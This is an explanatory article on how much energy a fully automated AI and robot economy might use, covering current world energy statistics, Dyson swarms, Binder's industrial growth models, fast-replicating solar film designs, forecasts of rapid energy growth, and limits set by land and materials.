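# How Much Energy a Superhuman AI Economy Could Use: Energy Growth, Economic Growth and the Dyson Sphere

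## Watts, orders of magnitude and the output of the Sun

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), most of it from burning coal, oil and gas. The Sun gives off roughly 19 trillion times as much, and almost all of that passes into empty space. Some people who write about the future of artificial intelligence expect an economy run by machines to close much of the gap. It might do so by building a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit the Sun and together capture much or all of its light. Others doubt that such an economy would grow so far or have any use for so much energy.

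A "superhuman AI economy" is one in which AI and robots can do all human work at least as well as people can. This includes mining, construction and repair as well as research and office work. The physical work matters a great deal for energy because, without capable robots, people would still have to mine the ore and install the solar panels, even if software were better than every engineer.

### Power, energy and present use

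A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which energy flows. One watt is one joule per second, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. A human body at rest uses about 100 watts. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, and the megawatt, gigawatt and terawatt are each a thousand times larger than the unit before. A gigawatt is therefore a billion watts, about the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt is a trillion watts.

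Agencies usually publish energy statistics as yearly totals, in exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules) for energy of all kinds and in terawatt-hours (TWh) for electricity. Dividing either total by the length of the year gives an average power in watts. One terawatt sustained for a year is 31.5 EJ, or 8,760 TWh.

The broadest total is primary energy, the energy people take from nature as fuel, sunlight or wind, before any conversion losses. The *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), from the Energy Institute, a professional body for people who work in energy, puts world supply in 2025 at more than 600 EJ, or about 19 terawatts, with fossil fuels providing 86 per cent. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts it at 655 EJ, or 20.8 terawatts, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). Statisticians differ over which fuels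 to count and how to convert some kinds of electricity into primary terms, but a 9 per cent gap hardly matters on a scale of factors of ten, so a round 20 terawatts is close enough here.

Much of this energy is wasted. About two-thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost as heat during combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025*. By the Energy Institute's figures, an electric car needs less than a third as much energy as a petrol car, so a country that switches to electric vehicles can use less primary energy while driving just as far.

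World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh in 2025, an average of 3.3 terawatts, or about a sixth of primary energy use. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* projects that it will reach 30,700 TWh, or 3.5 terawatts, in 2027. Anyone who compares "energy use" with the Sun's output therefore has to say whether they mean primary energy or electricity.

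AI uses very little of the world's electricity so far. All the world's data centres together consumed 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts and 1.7 per cent of world electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh for 2030, or 108 gigawatts. Much of that hardware does ordinary computing, so AI's share has to be estimated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, took the number of AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 and multiplied it by each chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. The result is about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. This is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement of actual use, because the chips do not all run at full power at once.

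Gartner, a market research firm, forecasts consumption instead of capacity. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, Gartner expects all data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026, with AI servers taking 31 per cent. That is an average of 20 gigawatts for the AI servers, without their cooling. So AI probably draws between 20 and 30 gigawatts. This is roughly a thousandth of the world's primary energy use, but it is growing fast. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA.

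An economy's output and its energy use can grow at different rates. Real GDP (gross domestic product) measures output adjusted for inflation. Its growth is the average growth of all goods and services, weighted by their shares of spending, which causes difficulties when some goods multiply far faster than others. Energy intensity is the energy used per unit of GDP. According to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, world GDP rose by 3.1 per cent in 2025 while energy demand rose by 1.3 per cent, so energy intensity fell by nearly 2 per cent. Economists call it relative decoupling when energy use rises more slowly than GDP, and absolute decoupling when energy use falls while GDP grows.

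### Thirteen orders of magnitude or fourteen

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Two orders make a factor of 100, six make a million, and fourteen make 100 trillion.

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing by primary energy use, 2 × 10¹³ watts, gives 1.9 × 10¹³, which is a little over thirteen orders of magnitude. Dividing by electricity use, 3.3 × 10¹² watts, gives 1.2 × 10¹⁴, a little over fourteen. Both figures are correct as division, and people who quote one or the other have usually just picked a different starting point. (Starting from the 20 to 30 gigawatts that AI draws, the gap is sixteen orders.)

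For most purposes, thirteen orders of magnitude is a better figure than fourteen for the gap between present electricity use and the Sun's output. The higher figure compares electricity with sunlight, and no collector turns all the light that falls on it into electricity. In *Galactic-Scale Energy*, on Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy assumes that solar power is 20 per cent efficient. At that efficiency, a swarm that captured the Sun's whole output would deliver 7.6 × 10²⁵ watts of electricity, which is 2.3 × 10¹³ times present electricity use, or about 13.4 orders of magnitude more.

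Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. That light spreads evenly in all directions, so by the time it reaches Earth it covers a sphere 150 million kilometres in radius, and Earth blocks a disc only 6,371 kilometres in radius. The top of the atmosphere receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 8,500 times humanity's primary energy use. If energy use grew by four orders of magnitude, it would slightly exceed all the sunlight that arrives at Earth. It would have to grow by another nine orders of magnitude to match the Sun's output.

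### From Stapledon to Sagan

The idea of using all of a star's energy began in fiction. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) describes solar systems wrapped in "a gauze of light-traps" that catch sunlight that would otherwise escape. The physicist Freeman Dyson credited the novel with the original idea, as the astronomer Jason Wright notes in a 2020 review.

Freeman Dyson wanted to find extraterrestrial life. In a short 1960 paper, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, he argued that a technological species whose industry keeps growing exponentially will soon, by astronomical standards, outgrow the energy of its planet, and could end up occupying "an artificial biosphere which completely surrounds its parent star". All the energy it used would eventually become waste heat, which it would have to radiate away. Such a star should therefore glow in the infrared,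 at wavelengths of around ten micrometres, and astronomers could look for the glow.

Dyson's argument relies on compound growth. In a passage that Preposterous Universe's *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet* (2008) reprints, he allowed 3,000 years for population and industry to expand by a factor of 10¹² at 1 per cent a year. He rounded cautiously, since 3,000 years of growth at that rate gives a factor of about nine trillion. Multiplying today's primary energy use by nine trillion gives about half the Sun's entire output, so even growth this slow would match the Sun in little more than 3,000 years if it lasted. The calculation gives no reason to think that growth does last, but Dyson's case for a search required only that some species somewhere might have kept growing.

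Replying the same year to letters from readers who had pictured a solid ball, Dyson wrote that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star" and that a rigid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible". One reason, Wright explains, is that a star exerts no net gravitational pull on a uniform closed shell around it, so nothing would hold the shell in place, and any small push could send it drifting into the star. The phrase "Dyson sphere", which seems to have first appeared in a 1964 paper by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, is still used as a loose name for the general idea.

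Kardashev wanted to know what sort of civilisation could send information between the stars, and he classified civilisations by how much power they controlled. In his definitions, as quoted by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, a Type I civilisation was near the level Earth had then reached, about 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilisation could harness the radiation of its own star, at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a Type III civilisation controlled energy on the scale of its galaxy, at 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Humanity passed the original Type I level long ago and now uses about five times as much power.

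The astronomer Carl Sagan later made the scale more regular. Sagan put Type 1 at 10¹⁶ watts, Type 2 at 10²⁶ and Type 3 at 10³⁶, so that each step is a factor of ten billion, and supplied a formula for the values in between:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Twenty terawatts gives (13.3 − 6) / 10, or 0.73. Robert Gray, who spent years searching for radio signals from other civilisations, worked out values of 0.58 for 1800, 0.61 for 1900 and 0.72 for 2015. The decimals are easy to misread. A score of 0.73 looks like three-quarters of the way to Type 1, but each tenth of a point is a factor of ten, and humanity is short of Type 1 by a factor of 500. Sagan's round numbers are also only loosely tied to real planets and stars: Type 1 is about a seventeenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and Type 2 is about a quarter of what the Sun gives off.

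### The steps between here and the Sun

The table starts from present primary energy use, 2 × 10¹³ watts. Ten doublings multiply energy use by just over 1,000.

| Level of energy use | Power (watts) | Multiple of present use | Doublings from present use | Share of the Sun's output | Sagan's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 | 0 | 1 part in 19 trillion | 0.73 |
| 100 times | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 100 | 6.6 | 1 part in 190 billion | 0.93 |
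| 1,000 times | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,000 | 10 | 1 part in 19 billion | 1.03 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 | 13 | 1 part in 2.2 billion | 1.12 |
| A million times | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1 part in 19 million | 1.33 |
| The whole Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion | 44 | all of it | 2.06 |

Anyone who prefers to start from electricity should add between two and three doublings to reach the last row.

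An economy could use a million times as much energy as ours and still take only one part in 19 million of the Sun's light. It would need another 24 doublings to use all of it, so "vastly more energy than today" and "a Dyson swarm around the whole Sun" are very different claims. The later doublings add far more energy than the earlier ones, and the last adds half the output of the Sun. An economy that used 1 per cent of the Sun's output would already have completed more than 37 of the 44 doublings between today's energy use and the full output.

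A quantity growing continuously at an annual rate g doubles every 0.693/g years, so doubling takes 69 years at 1 per cent a year and about seven at 10 per cent. According to the Energy Institute, world energy demand has grown six-fold in the last 75 years. That is about 2.4 per cent a year, or a doubling every 29 years. At that pace, demand would reach the Sun's total output in some 1,300 years.

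Murphy gets much the same answer in Do the Math. He finds that energy use in the United States has grown by 2.9 per cent a year since 1650, and lowers the rate to 2.3 per cent so that use rises tenfold every century. At that rate, growth of thirteen orders of magnitude takes thirteen centuries. Murphy takes the absurdity of the result as proof that growth at such rates has to stop, whereas Dyson saw a reason to look for stars that somebody had surrounded. Both assume a fixed growth rate typical of an industry that people build and run. The 44 doublings would take 220 years if energy supply doubled every five years, and 44 years if it doubled every year.

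## How fast an automated economy could multiply its energy supply

The past pace of one doubling every 29 years depended on human workers, whose numbers grow slowly. If machines did the work instead, an economy could add power stations as fast as its existing equipment could produce more equipment. Engineers can estimate that speed from facts such as how much steel a factory needs and how much energy it takes to make a solar panel.

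### Machines that build machines

Factories, power lines and machine tools are physical capital, meaning equipment used to produce other goods. A country can always put some of its output into making more capital, but at present it soon runs short of workers to operate the new equipment. According to Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), this is why people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Binder, who has a doctorate in physics and works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

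Robots that could do all human work would remove the shortage, since factories could then make workers along with everything else. Extra output would go into more factories and robots, so growth would compound. Its rate would depend on how long the whole stock of equipment takes to make a copy of itself.

Economists have reached a similar conclusion with more abstract models. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, finds that growth theory often predicts explosive growth by default once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that this is partly because a larger economy also does more research, which raises productivity everywhere. Growth therefore speeds up as the economy expands. Epoch AI considers this strong evidence but not proof, because other bottlenecks may be holding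 growth to its present rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that research productivity has fallen sharply, so each new idea takes more research than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth can still accelerate as long as the returns to research diminish slowly enough.

Binder sidesteps this dispute by assuming no new ideas beyond those needed to automate labour. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries. Binder adds data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out, and then works out the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if it consumed nothing and reinvested everything. This is the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John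 von Neumann. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the output of every industry, A the materials and services each one uses up, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, K the equipment needed per unit of yearly output, and g the growth rate. Only one value of g lets all the industries grow together with positive output, and that value is the maximum the economy can sustain. With a single industry the sum is easy. If equipment worth 100 produces, after materials and repairs, another 60 worth of equipment each year, then g is 0.6 a year and the stock doubles in 0.693/0.6, or about 1.2 years.

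Binder gets a rate of 0.61 a year if labour is free and factories keep their present hours. Robots and computers do cost money, but little compared with what they replace. A $30,000 robot body working nearly around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The table below adds the costs one at a time. "Emergency" operation means that every plant runs day and night with realistic stops for maintenance, as in wartime, while "non-stop" operation is a theoretical maximum with no stops.

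| Costs included so far | Emergency: growth per year | Emergency: doubling time (years) | Non-stop: growth per year | Non-stop: doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1.38 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.9 | 1.26 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 2.2 | 0.57 | 1.2 |

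Binder expects a robot economy to run somewhere between the two modes, which gives the headline figure of a doubling every year. That figure assumes the economy reinvests everything it makes. The last row instead uses a standard economic model of how much people would choose to consume, which puts the doubling time closer to two years in emergency operation. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time would also rise to about two years at present operating hours. Tables for other rich countries give similar results, so the findings don't depend on features unique to American industry.

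### Why energy holds back the rest

An industry's payback time is how long its equipment must run to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. An industry with a payback time of T years cannot grow faster than 1/T a year, and the economy as a whole cannot keep growing faster than an industry that everything else depends on.

In an economy that still burns fossil fuels, Binder finds payback times of about 40 days for oil and gas extraction, 30 for electricity and 29 for machine tools, so energy is the slowest sector by a small margin. Switching to solar power raises the payback time for electricity to 1.6 years, while machine tools stay at 29 days. Almost all of a solar farm is equipment that must be made before it generates any power, whereas a gas-fired power station is comparatively cheap to build and its fuel is bought as it runs. The 1.6-year payback time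 alone would cap growth at 0.64 a year. Including the demands of every other industry lowers the cap for the solar-powered economy to 0.48 a year, a doubling every 1.4 years. The corresponding figure for the fossil-fuelled economy is 1.15 a year. Both figures assume that equipment used only to serve human workers is scrapped.

Fossil fuels could not power this growth for long. Binder estimates that making the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Nuclear power would allow only slightly faster growth than solar, at 0.50 a year against 0.45 in an earlier version of the model that gave the solar farms four hours of battery storage. One reader objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so a realistic solar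 economy built with today's methods might grow somewhat more slowly than these figures suggest.

Even if energy were free, the fossil-fuelled economy's maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would then be the slowest sectors.

All of these rates assume an economy already reorganised for growth, with machinery making up 17 per cent of output, compared with about 1 per cent in America today. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change industry by industry, while keeping everyone's consumption at or above its present level. Energy also grows slowly in this model, because it is already a large sector and needs a lot of equipment to expand. If the economy saves half its output and new equipment takes half a year to come into use, energy supply doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again after another 2.3. These times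 are counted from full automation and exclude the years needed to reach it.

### A solar panel made to last one year

Binder next looks for the energy system that could copy itself fastest, whether or not it uses existing methods. The central quantity is energy payback time, the time a system must run to produce the energy used to build it. Suppose a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ, a million joules) to make and yields 10 MJ a day, so its payback time is ten days. Even if every joule went into making more panels, the energy supply could grow by at most a tenth each day, doubling about every seven days. In general, the growth rate g cannot exceed 1/T, where T is now the energy payback time.

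Present-day silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and most of their mass helps them survive 25 years outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last longer than it takes to make its replacement. Binder therefore designs everything for one year of use. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, like the sheeting farmers lay over crops, and machines would roll it out and staple it to the ground. The film contains two half-micrometre layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. One layer absorbs visible light and the other absorbs the near-infrared that passes through the first, an arrangement known as a tandem cell.

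At a sunny site the ground receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. A panel that converts 25 per cent of this to electricity, then loses a fifth of that output to dust, heat and wiring, delivers 40 watts per square metre. Making the film takes about 4.1 MJ per square metre, or 0.10 MJ for each watt delivered. The panel generates that much energy in roughly 100,000 seconds, a little over a day.

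A useful system also needs cables, converters and, for a steady supply, storage. For storage, Binder uses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let the iron rust as they discharge. The table gives the energy needed to build each part, in MJ per watt of average power delivered. The last column gives the energy needed if producing every material took only the thermodynamic minimum.

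| Design | Panel | Cables and converters | Storage | Total | Payback today (days) | Payback at the thermodynamic minimum (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no storage | 0.10 | 0.05 | none | 0.15 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Sent 1,000 km, no storage | 0.11 | 0.95 | none | 1.06 | 12.3 | 4.3 |
| Used on site, with storage | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Sent 1,000 km, with storage | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
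| Sent 3,000 km, with storage | 0.20 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 2.45 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

Over long distances, the transmission line takes far more energy than the panel. Adding storage reduces the total energy needed at 1,000 kilometres, because a line that carries steady power day and night needs much less aluminium than one that carries the same energy around midday. The last column is only about three times better than the one beside it, so perfect manufacturing would bring little more than a one-time speed-up.

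These payback times leave out two things, the first of which is delay. Energy used to smelt metal today yields no energy until the finished panel is in the sun, and a fast-growing economy could have put it to other uses in the meantime. If the growth rate is g and the delay is τ, the effective energy input rises by a factor of e^(gτ). For the 1,000-kilometre design with storage, Binder puts the average delay at 2.4 days, assuming that all the factories stand side by side and materials never wait for robots. This delay lowers the maximum growth rate from 35 a year to 29.

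The second omission is the energy that goes into the factories themselves. Normally this hardly matters, because a smelter spreads the cost of its own construction over decades of output. In an economy growing at rate g, however, the average piece of equipment is only 1/g old, so there has been little output to spread the cost over. The payback time becomes T₀ + gC, where T₀ is the figure in the table and C measures how much energy is tied up in the factories. Setting growth equal to its maximum gives

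gT₀ + g²C = 1

For the same design, T₀ is 10.4 days and C is 154 days², including 46 days² from aluminium smelting. Solving for g gives 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

With the delays included as well, the doubling time is 16 days. It is 23 days for the other 1,000-kilometre design, which has no storage, and 9 and 10 days for the two designs that use power on site. When Binder adds a wait of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

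Some of the assumptions are demanding. Perovskite tandem cells have reached 28 per cent efficiency in laboratories, but nobody yet makes them at commercial scale. The catalyst in the battery has run for hundreds of hours and would have to last for 8,760. Robots must be so plentiful that labour never causes a delay. Binder also relied on Anthropic's AI model Claude to sketch the 36 kinds of plant in the supply chain and estimate how long each would take to build. In these sketches, most plants are between one and six times lighter than their closest equivalents in American industry, and the delivery fleet is nineteen times lighter.

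That last problem has less effect on the estimate. When Binder replaces the equipment in the sketched plants with the amounts industry uses today, the doubling time rises from 13 days to 32, so the estimate is still "weeks" even if the factory assumptions are far off. It depends much more on the thin, short-lived film and on whether the rest of the economy can keep up.

### From 20 terawatts to 6 petawatts

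Binder's film would deliver about 6 petawatts (6,000 terawatts) if it covered all the land on Earth. Nobody would want to cover that much, and shortages of some materials might lower the limit, but it is a convenient endpoint for comparing the two growth rates. Going from 20 terawatts to 6 petawatts is a 300-fold increase, or a little over eight doublings.

At 0.48 a year this takes 12 years, and at one doubling every 16 days it takes 132 days. Solar panels produce only electricity, so a fairer starting point would be today's electricity supply of 3.3 terawatts. That adds between two and three doublings and raises the times to nearly 16 years and just under six months. Neither pair of figures includes the slow start, when an economy of shops and offices converts to one of foundries. The conversion would add a few years at the slower growth rate. It would matter far more at the faster rate,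 where it could easily take longer than all the doublings that follow.

Both rates describe industry on Earth and may not hold in space. If the 16-day doubling time did hold, energy use would grow from its present level to the whole output of the Sun, 44 doublings, in less than two years. The 0.48 comes from American factories, which rely on American roads and ores and, where needed, a breathable atmosphere. Binder's plastic film uses carbon from coal, oil and gas, and the batteries need oxygen from the air. Some parts of the system would be easier to build in orbit, where sunlight is nearly seven times as strong as the average at a sunny site on the ground and can be continuous. Other parts would be harder to build there, so a payback time calculated for Earth is a poor guide to the payback time in orbit.

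Distance also slows growth, because shipping time counts as a delay in the formula for delays. Suppose that materials spend six months in transit between planets. In an economy that grows at 0.48 a year, that delay is equivalent to needing about 27 per cent more energy to make them. In one that doubles every 16 days, it is equivalent to needing about 2,700 times as much. An economy that had to ship its parts across the solar system could not keep up that pace. It would have to slow down or make nearly everything where it used it.

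### Three stages

Binder's calculations begin when the robots are ready. *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025) starts earlier and describes three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers what to build and how, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots take over the physical work, and factories run by AI could copy themselves about once a year using existing technology, and faster as the technology improves. The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the scale of molecules. Based on how costs fall with experience and how quickly living things reproduce, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that such machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, though they regard this as very uncertain.

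The second stage agrees well with Binder's yearly doubling, which is somewhat reassuring because the authors worked with much less detailed data. The first stage has no counterpart in Binder's series, and it could shorten the slow start considerably if AI managers really did get ten times as much out of human workers.

The two accounts differ on the third stage. Binder estimates that plastic sheeting and aluminium cable could allow at least the energy supply to double in a matter of weeks, and doubts that nanotechnology would be much faster. A nanotechnological power grid would still have to store energy overnight and send it across country, and the strength of chemical bonds limits batteries of any design. Binder cannot rule out doublings every few days if a nanotechnological economy did everything locally. Some algae double every couple of hours, but they do not generate electricity or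 bear structural loads.

### Chips, construction, machinery and regulation

The best-informed critics accept that equipment can copy itself and look for the piece that would be hardest to copy. One reader of Binder's series suggested advanced computer chips. The factories that make them depend on long, intricate supply chains, and it is unclear whether any amount of money could double their output every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that raising the sector's production can make up for longer lead times. The reader still thought chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, if not the first.

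Input-output tables cannot show how fast chip production could grow, because they record what a chip factory buys only in dollars. A lithography machine that only one firm knows how to make looks the same in them as any other expensive machine. Production of older, simpler chips would be easier to expand, and those chips might be enough for much of the work. If energy supply could double only four times, it would still reach about 320 terawatts, sixteen times what humanity uses now.

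Construction time is easier to deal with. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If robots never improve on this, and every structure has an effective delay of two years and every piece of equipment six months, the growth rate in Binder's model drops from 0.79 a year to 0.46. The economy then doubles in a year and a half instead of ten or eleven months. Delays would slow the scheme for doubling every 16 days far more, which is one reason it uses rolls of film and avoids large nuclear plants.

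Binder concedes that the argument is weaker for complex machinery in general. Mining and smelting look unlikely to hold back an economy that grows as fast as the minimal solar design. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains and finer manufacturing, and Binder thinks it plausible that these would limit the economy to slower growth, but has no way to calculate how much slower. So the 16-day figure is an upper bound on speed for one sector, and nobody has shown that the rest of the economy could come close to it.

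Davidson and Hadshar guess that shortages of natural resources will not stop the growth, because efficiency, substitution and better mining have always got around them before. A commenter answered that humanity spent most of its history at the Malthusian limit, where the food supply holds back population, and would have grown much faster with unlimited good land. Both observations are true of the periods they describe, but which one fits an economy 300 times larger than ours depends on the materials it needs.

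Machines may also be unable to do some jobs. Binder points out that if people still had to perform one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. That is a little over four doublings, about half the number needed to go from 20 terawatts to 6 petawatts.

Binder expects regulation to slow the process but thinks that stopping the process would be very hard, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and a state or country that refused would see its neighbours grow rich and well armed. He expects that eventually "someone would say yes". This may be right, but it is a prediction about politics, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it. It also assumes that somebody would want to keep reinvesting in such a huge amount of production, whoever ended up using it. A reader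 who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum made the general complaint that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

### Forecasts of a thousandfold rise

In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, moderated a written dialogue about AI timelines between three forecasters: Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. They estimated how long it would take before AI could replace 99 per cent of the jobs that people could then do remotely. The median estimates were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Kokotajlo and Erdil also estimated the year in which the energy consumption of "humanity or its descendants" would be a thousand times greater than in 2023. Kokotajlo's median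 was 2031 and Erdil's was 2177.

Kokotajlo later explained that the early date assumed AGI in about 2027, superintelligence within a year, and a self-replicating robot economy within three years after that. Until the robots arrived, energy use would be much the same as everyone else expected. A thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, which would last more than 14 years at Binder's growth rate of 0.48 a year, or about five months at 16 days per doubling. Fitting them into the three years after superintelligence would require a doubling about every three and a half months. American industry with robots in place of workers could not grow that fast, so the forecast requires superintelligence to quickly develop something closer to the minimal solar design. It also requires more energy than sunlight on land could supply, since a thousand times present use is 20 petawatts and Binder's solar film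 would reach only 6 petawatts.

Erdil objected mostly to the kind of argument involved, saying that one can tell a compelling story for such a rise within 10 or 20 years and another against it, and that it is hard to judge how far to trust either. Kokotajlo thought that building models and arguing about them was a better guide to whether a conclusion was true than whether it seemed wild. Erdil also expected an energy boom, but a slower one. Steady growth that reached a thousandfold increase in 2177 would average about 4.5 per cent a year, nearly twice the average of the past 75 years.

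A commenter on the dialogue was much more sceptical and put the probability of a thousandfold rise within 10 to 20 years below 0.1 per cent. The commenter argued that world energy use had never doubled in much less than 20 years, that a sizeable power station takes 5 to 10 years to build, and that known reserves of coal, oil and gas would last under three months at a thousand times the present rate of use. Others objected that nobody expected today's human industry to grow that fast. Binder's later work partly supports them. If full automation arrived soon, existing production methods alone might bring a several-hundredfold rise within 20 years, and past doubling times would be a bad guide. But the commenter's 0.1 per cent covered the whole chain of events, including automation arriving early and governments allowing it to continue. Anyone who doubts those steps can accept all of Binder's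 arithmetic and still give a low probability, though going as low as 0.1 per cent requires near certainty.

Arguments like this one prompted Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026). The paper says that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to build. It proposes choosing a technology, defining it precisely, specifying what the AI can do and how many copies exist, and then estimating how long the work would take. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Binder's study of energy production. As evidence that such exercises aren't hopeless, the paper cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. This was four decades before one reached space, though the paper acknowledges that it picked successful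 examples.

Epoch AI would like future studies to vary their assumptions about AI, for example by supposing that it thinks a hundred times faster than people. Faster thinking could greatly shorten the years spent inventing and testing a new kind of solar panel. It would probably help much less once the panels were in production, because copper would still take about a week to refine and the panels would still produce power only in daylight.

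## How much energy can be used on Earth

At the slower of Binder's two growth rates, 0.48 a year, an automated economy would multiply its energy use by a hundred in under ten years. By then the size of the planet would start to limit growth. Earth has a fixed area of sunny land and a limited supply of some ores, and it can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Heat sets the tightest limit for every large source of energy except solar panels on the ground.

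### Sunlight and land

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at a rate of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, an average of 340 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Clouds, air and ground reflect about 30 per cent of it, and the air absorbs some of the rest. A sunny site receives 200 watts per square metre, of which Binder's solar film would turn 40 into electricity. Covering all 149 million square kilometres of the world's land with this film would generate 6 petawatts, or 3.5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because the calculation treats all land as sunny, including Siberia and Antarctica.

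Murphy estimates about 7 petawatts in Do the Math, assuming that Earth absorbs 70 per cent of sunlight, land covers 28 per cent of the globe and the efficiency is 20 per cent. The two estimates agree partly because Binder also assumes a net efficiency of 20 per cent for the film. Better cells could roughly double the output, since the theoretical limit for a two-layer cell is about 46 per cent. Covering the oceans as well as the land would raise output from 6 petawatts to 20. Covering only a tenth of the land would yield 600 terawatts, thirty times present energy use.

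Murphy wanted to show how little extra time for growth each additional resource allows. If energy use starts at 12 terawatts and grows tenfold every century, it reaches the 7-petawatt limit after 275 years. Perfectly efficient panels allow another 70 years of growth, covering the oceans another 55, and capturing the light that Earth now reflects only 16 more. In an economy that grew at 0.48 a year, perfect efficiency would add a little over three years.

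Nuclear fusion needs little land and has abundant fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, could release 1.6 × 10¹³ exajoules. That would supply the world for 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use, or 25 million years at a thousand times that rate. Uranium in today's kind of reactor would last about nine years if it had to supply all the energy the world now uses.

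### Which materials run short

Binder also estimates how much of each element the solar film, cables and batteries would need. In the table below, reserves are deposits that companies could mine at a profit today, while resources include deposits that might become worth mining later. All masses are in millions of tonnes. The last column shows the reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

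| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 6 PW | Reserves | Resources | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 18 | at most 0.19 | not given | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 74 | 6.0 | not given | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 1,546 | 140 | over 350 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 163,971 | 87,000 | over 260,000 | 3,200 TW |

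Caesium and iodine run short first, after fewer than two doublings of present energy use. Neither shortage looks insurmountable. Only the light-absorbing layer contains caesium, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. Seawater holds plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more. A tin shortage is harder to judge because Binder names no substitute. Nearly all the nickel goes into the batteries, so a different type of battery could avoid a nickel shortage.

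The masses in the table suggest that copper would run short long before panels covered most of the land, which is when Binder expects a shortage. Even the wider copper resources would support only 1,700 terawatts, from panels covering a little over a quarter of the land. Aluminium already carries the current in this design's long-distance lines, and it could replace copper in much of the local wiring too, although the cables would be thicker.

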